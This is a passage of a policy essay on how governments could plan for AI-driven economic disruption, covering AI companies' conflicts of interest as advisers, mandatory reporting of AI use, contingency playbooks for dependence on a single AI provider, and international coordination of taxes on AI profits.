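Governments need AI companies' help to plan, because the companies are the first to know what their systems can do and who uses them. But the companies also have a lot to gain from shaping the plan. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz (Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*), an investment firm that has helped fund the industry's largest political committee. Nvidia co-sponsored a task force whose December 2026 final report proposes policies to support workers through disruption (SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*). These ties don't show that anyone gave bad advice, but they give the public a reason to want other advisers too.

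Anthropic's economic scenarios present a similar conflict of interest. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a critical article in Truthdig, reports that in the company's most extreme scenario, output grows 15% a year and almost one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic implied a possible market of $40 trillion a year, based on the economic value of knowledge workers worldwide. A forecast of mass displacement can therefore be both a warning to governments and a sales pitch to investors. Such a forecast may still be correct, but a finance ministry should produce its own.

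Voluntary cooperation probably won't give the ministry the data it needs. Under the White House accord, companies agreed to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Those audits would not measure effects on jobs. A law could require large providers to report each quarter how much AI each industry buys and what kinds of work the AI does. Statisticians would keep each provider's figures confidential and publish only totals, as they already do with business surveys.

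RAND also recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, covering everything from sharing information to emergency intervention. For example, suppose a benefits agency runs on one company's model and the company threatens to withdraw it during a dispute over a new tax. The playbook could give the government three steps:

1. The company must give 90 days' notice and explain its reasons.
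2. If talks fail, the agency switches to a second supplier that it has already tested.
3. If no supplier is ready, a court can order the company to continue the service for up to six months at the old price.

Governments would have to write these steps into contracts and laws beforehand. They should also practise the second, because an untested backup supplier may not work. Barr has said the advantage of the leading AI companies may be unprecedented, so a government's bargaining position could get worse the longer it waits.

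### Agreement between countries

RAND also recommends that countries coordinate AI taxes and trade measures. Countries already have a method for coordinating taxes. In 2021, more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. If a company earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, other countries can collect the missing $100 million, so the low rate no longer attracts the company. But in January 2026, the countries in the wider group adopted the G7's exemption for American companies. Each country can still apply a 15% minimum to the profits American companies report there.

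The same negotiations produced a draft rule that would have helped countries that use AI without owning it. It would have let them tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above a 10% margin, divided according to each country's share of sales. An AI company with $200 billion in sales and $60 billion in profit would have $40 billion above that margin, of which countries could tax $10 billion. A country with 3% of the sales could tax $300 million and, at a 25% rate, collect $75 million. The rule needed a treaty that could not take effect without the US, and Trump rejected the deal in January 2025.

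Governments should therefore not count on an agreement on taxing AI profits when they estimate revenue for the plan. Countries that want shared rules by the late 2030s still need to start soon, because talks on company taxation have already taken more than a decade.
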